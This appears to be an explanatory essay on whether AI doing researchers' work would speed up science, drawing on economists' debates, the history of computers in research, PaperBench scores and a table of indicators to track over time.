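When AI does half the work, progress speeds up slightly and then slows down, because the half left to people keeps getting harder. When AI does 90% of the work, progress becomes almost four times as fast before it slows. When AI does all of it, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. That is impossible, because companies would still have to build factories and power stations, and the time this takes would limit progress.

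Engineers have used computers to design better chips, but people still did much of the work. This history is good evidence that using a technology to improve itself does not automatically accelerate progress. We can't infer from it what would happen if a machine could do all the research needed to design its successor, because no earlier machine could.

### Which fields might gain first

Aldighieri and Malpassi draw a different lesson from how quickly the university computers produced gains. Economists usually expect a new general-purpose technology to take decades to produce them, because people first have to reorganise their work around it. In science, the gains from computers came within years, because many researchers already knew what they wanted to do with them.

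The two economists expect AI to benefit the fields whose main constraint it removes more than the fields that adopt it fastest. A laboratory short of programmers might gain quickly, while one waiting for patients to recover might gain very little, even if both use the same AI. Benjamin Jones similarly expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software, where almost all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics.

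This inference is reasonable, but the university study is about one constraint. Electronic computers greatly reduced the work needed for calculation, while people still did most other research tasks. AI may remove several constraints at once, so the order in which fields gain could be harder to predict.

The university study suggests a test. If a field has plenty of well-defined problems and AI removes the main obstacle to solving them, results should appear within a few years. A long delay would suggest that something else was holding the field back.

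### Measuring AI's share of research

Benjamin Jones recommends measuring what share of a field's tasks AI can do reliably and more cheaply than people. He gives the example of PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers divided the work into 8,316 small tasks, and the best AI system scored 21%. AI has improved much since then, so the score is a poor guide to what current systems can do. Reproducing a finished paper also doesn't involve choosing a problem, which is the task most in dispute.

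Test scores can also make AI look more useful than it would be in research. Mathematics tests usually report the percentage of questions that AI answers correctly, so a right answer makes up for a wrong one. Jones points out that designing a rocket is different, because one mistake can ruin the project. If a project has ten steps and AI has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. Unless AI can check its own work reliably, people may have to check it, which would be a new task for them.

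National growth figures are a much less direct measure. Clancy noted in 2023 that the computing power used for AI had grown enormously over the previous decade without speeding up economic growth. But he and Besiroglu were debating AI far more advanced than any that existed then, so that record is weak evidence of what such AI would do.

### What would favour each reading

Researchers could settle more of this dispute by tracking the same things over several years.

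| What to measure | Favours lasting bottlenecks | Favours acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Levels off below about half | Passes 90% in many fields |
| Code and drafts compared with finished, useful results | Code and drafts grow much faster | Both grow at similar rates |
| Work left for people | Checking, preparing data and waiting use up the time saved | AI shortens these tasks too |
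| Fields that gain | Mostly software and mathematics | Experimental sciences as well |
| Time between similar improvements in AI | Stays the same or grows unless companies add people | Keeps shrinking without more people |

The last row is especially easy to misread because AI companies are spending much more on computing, which could shorten the time between improvements even if AI did none of the research. A fair comparison would adjust for spending and staff and count improvements of the same size.

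Counts of papers will also become less useful, because AI can make a paper easier to write without making a discovery easier. Measures like those in the six cases would be more reliable, such as the time needed to solve a crystal structure or how many days ahead weather forecasts remain useful. If AI does researchers' work well enough to speed up science, results like solved structures and better forecasts should come faster for the same money and number of people.
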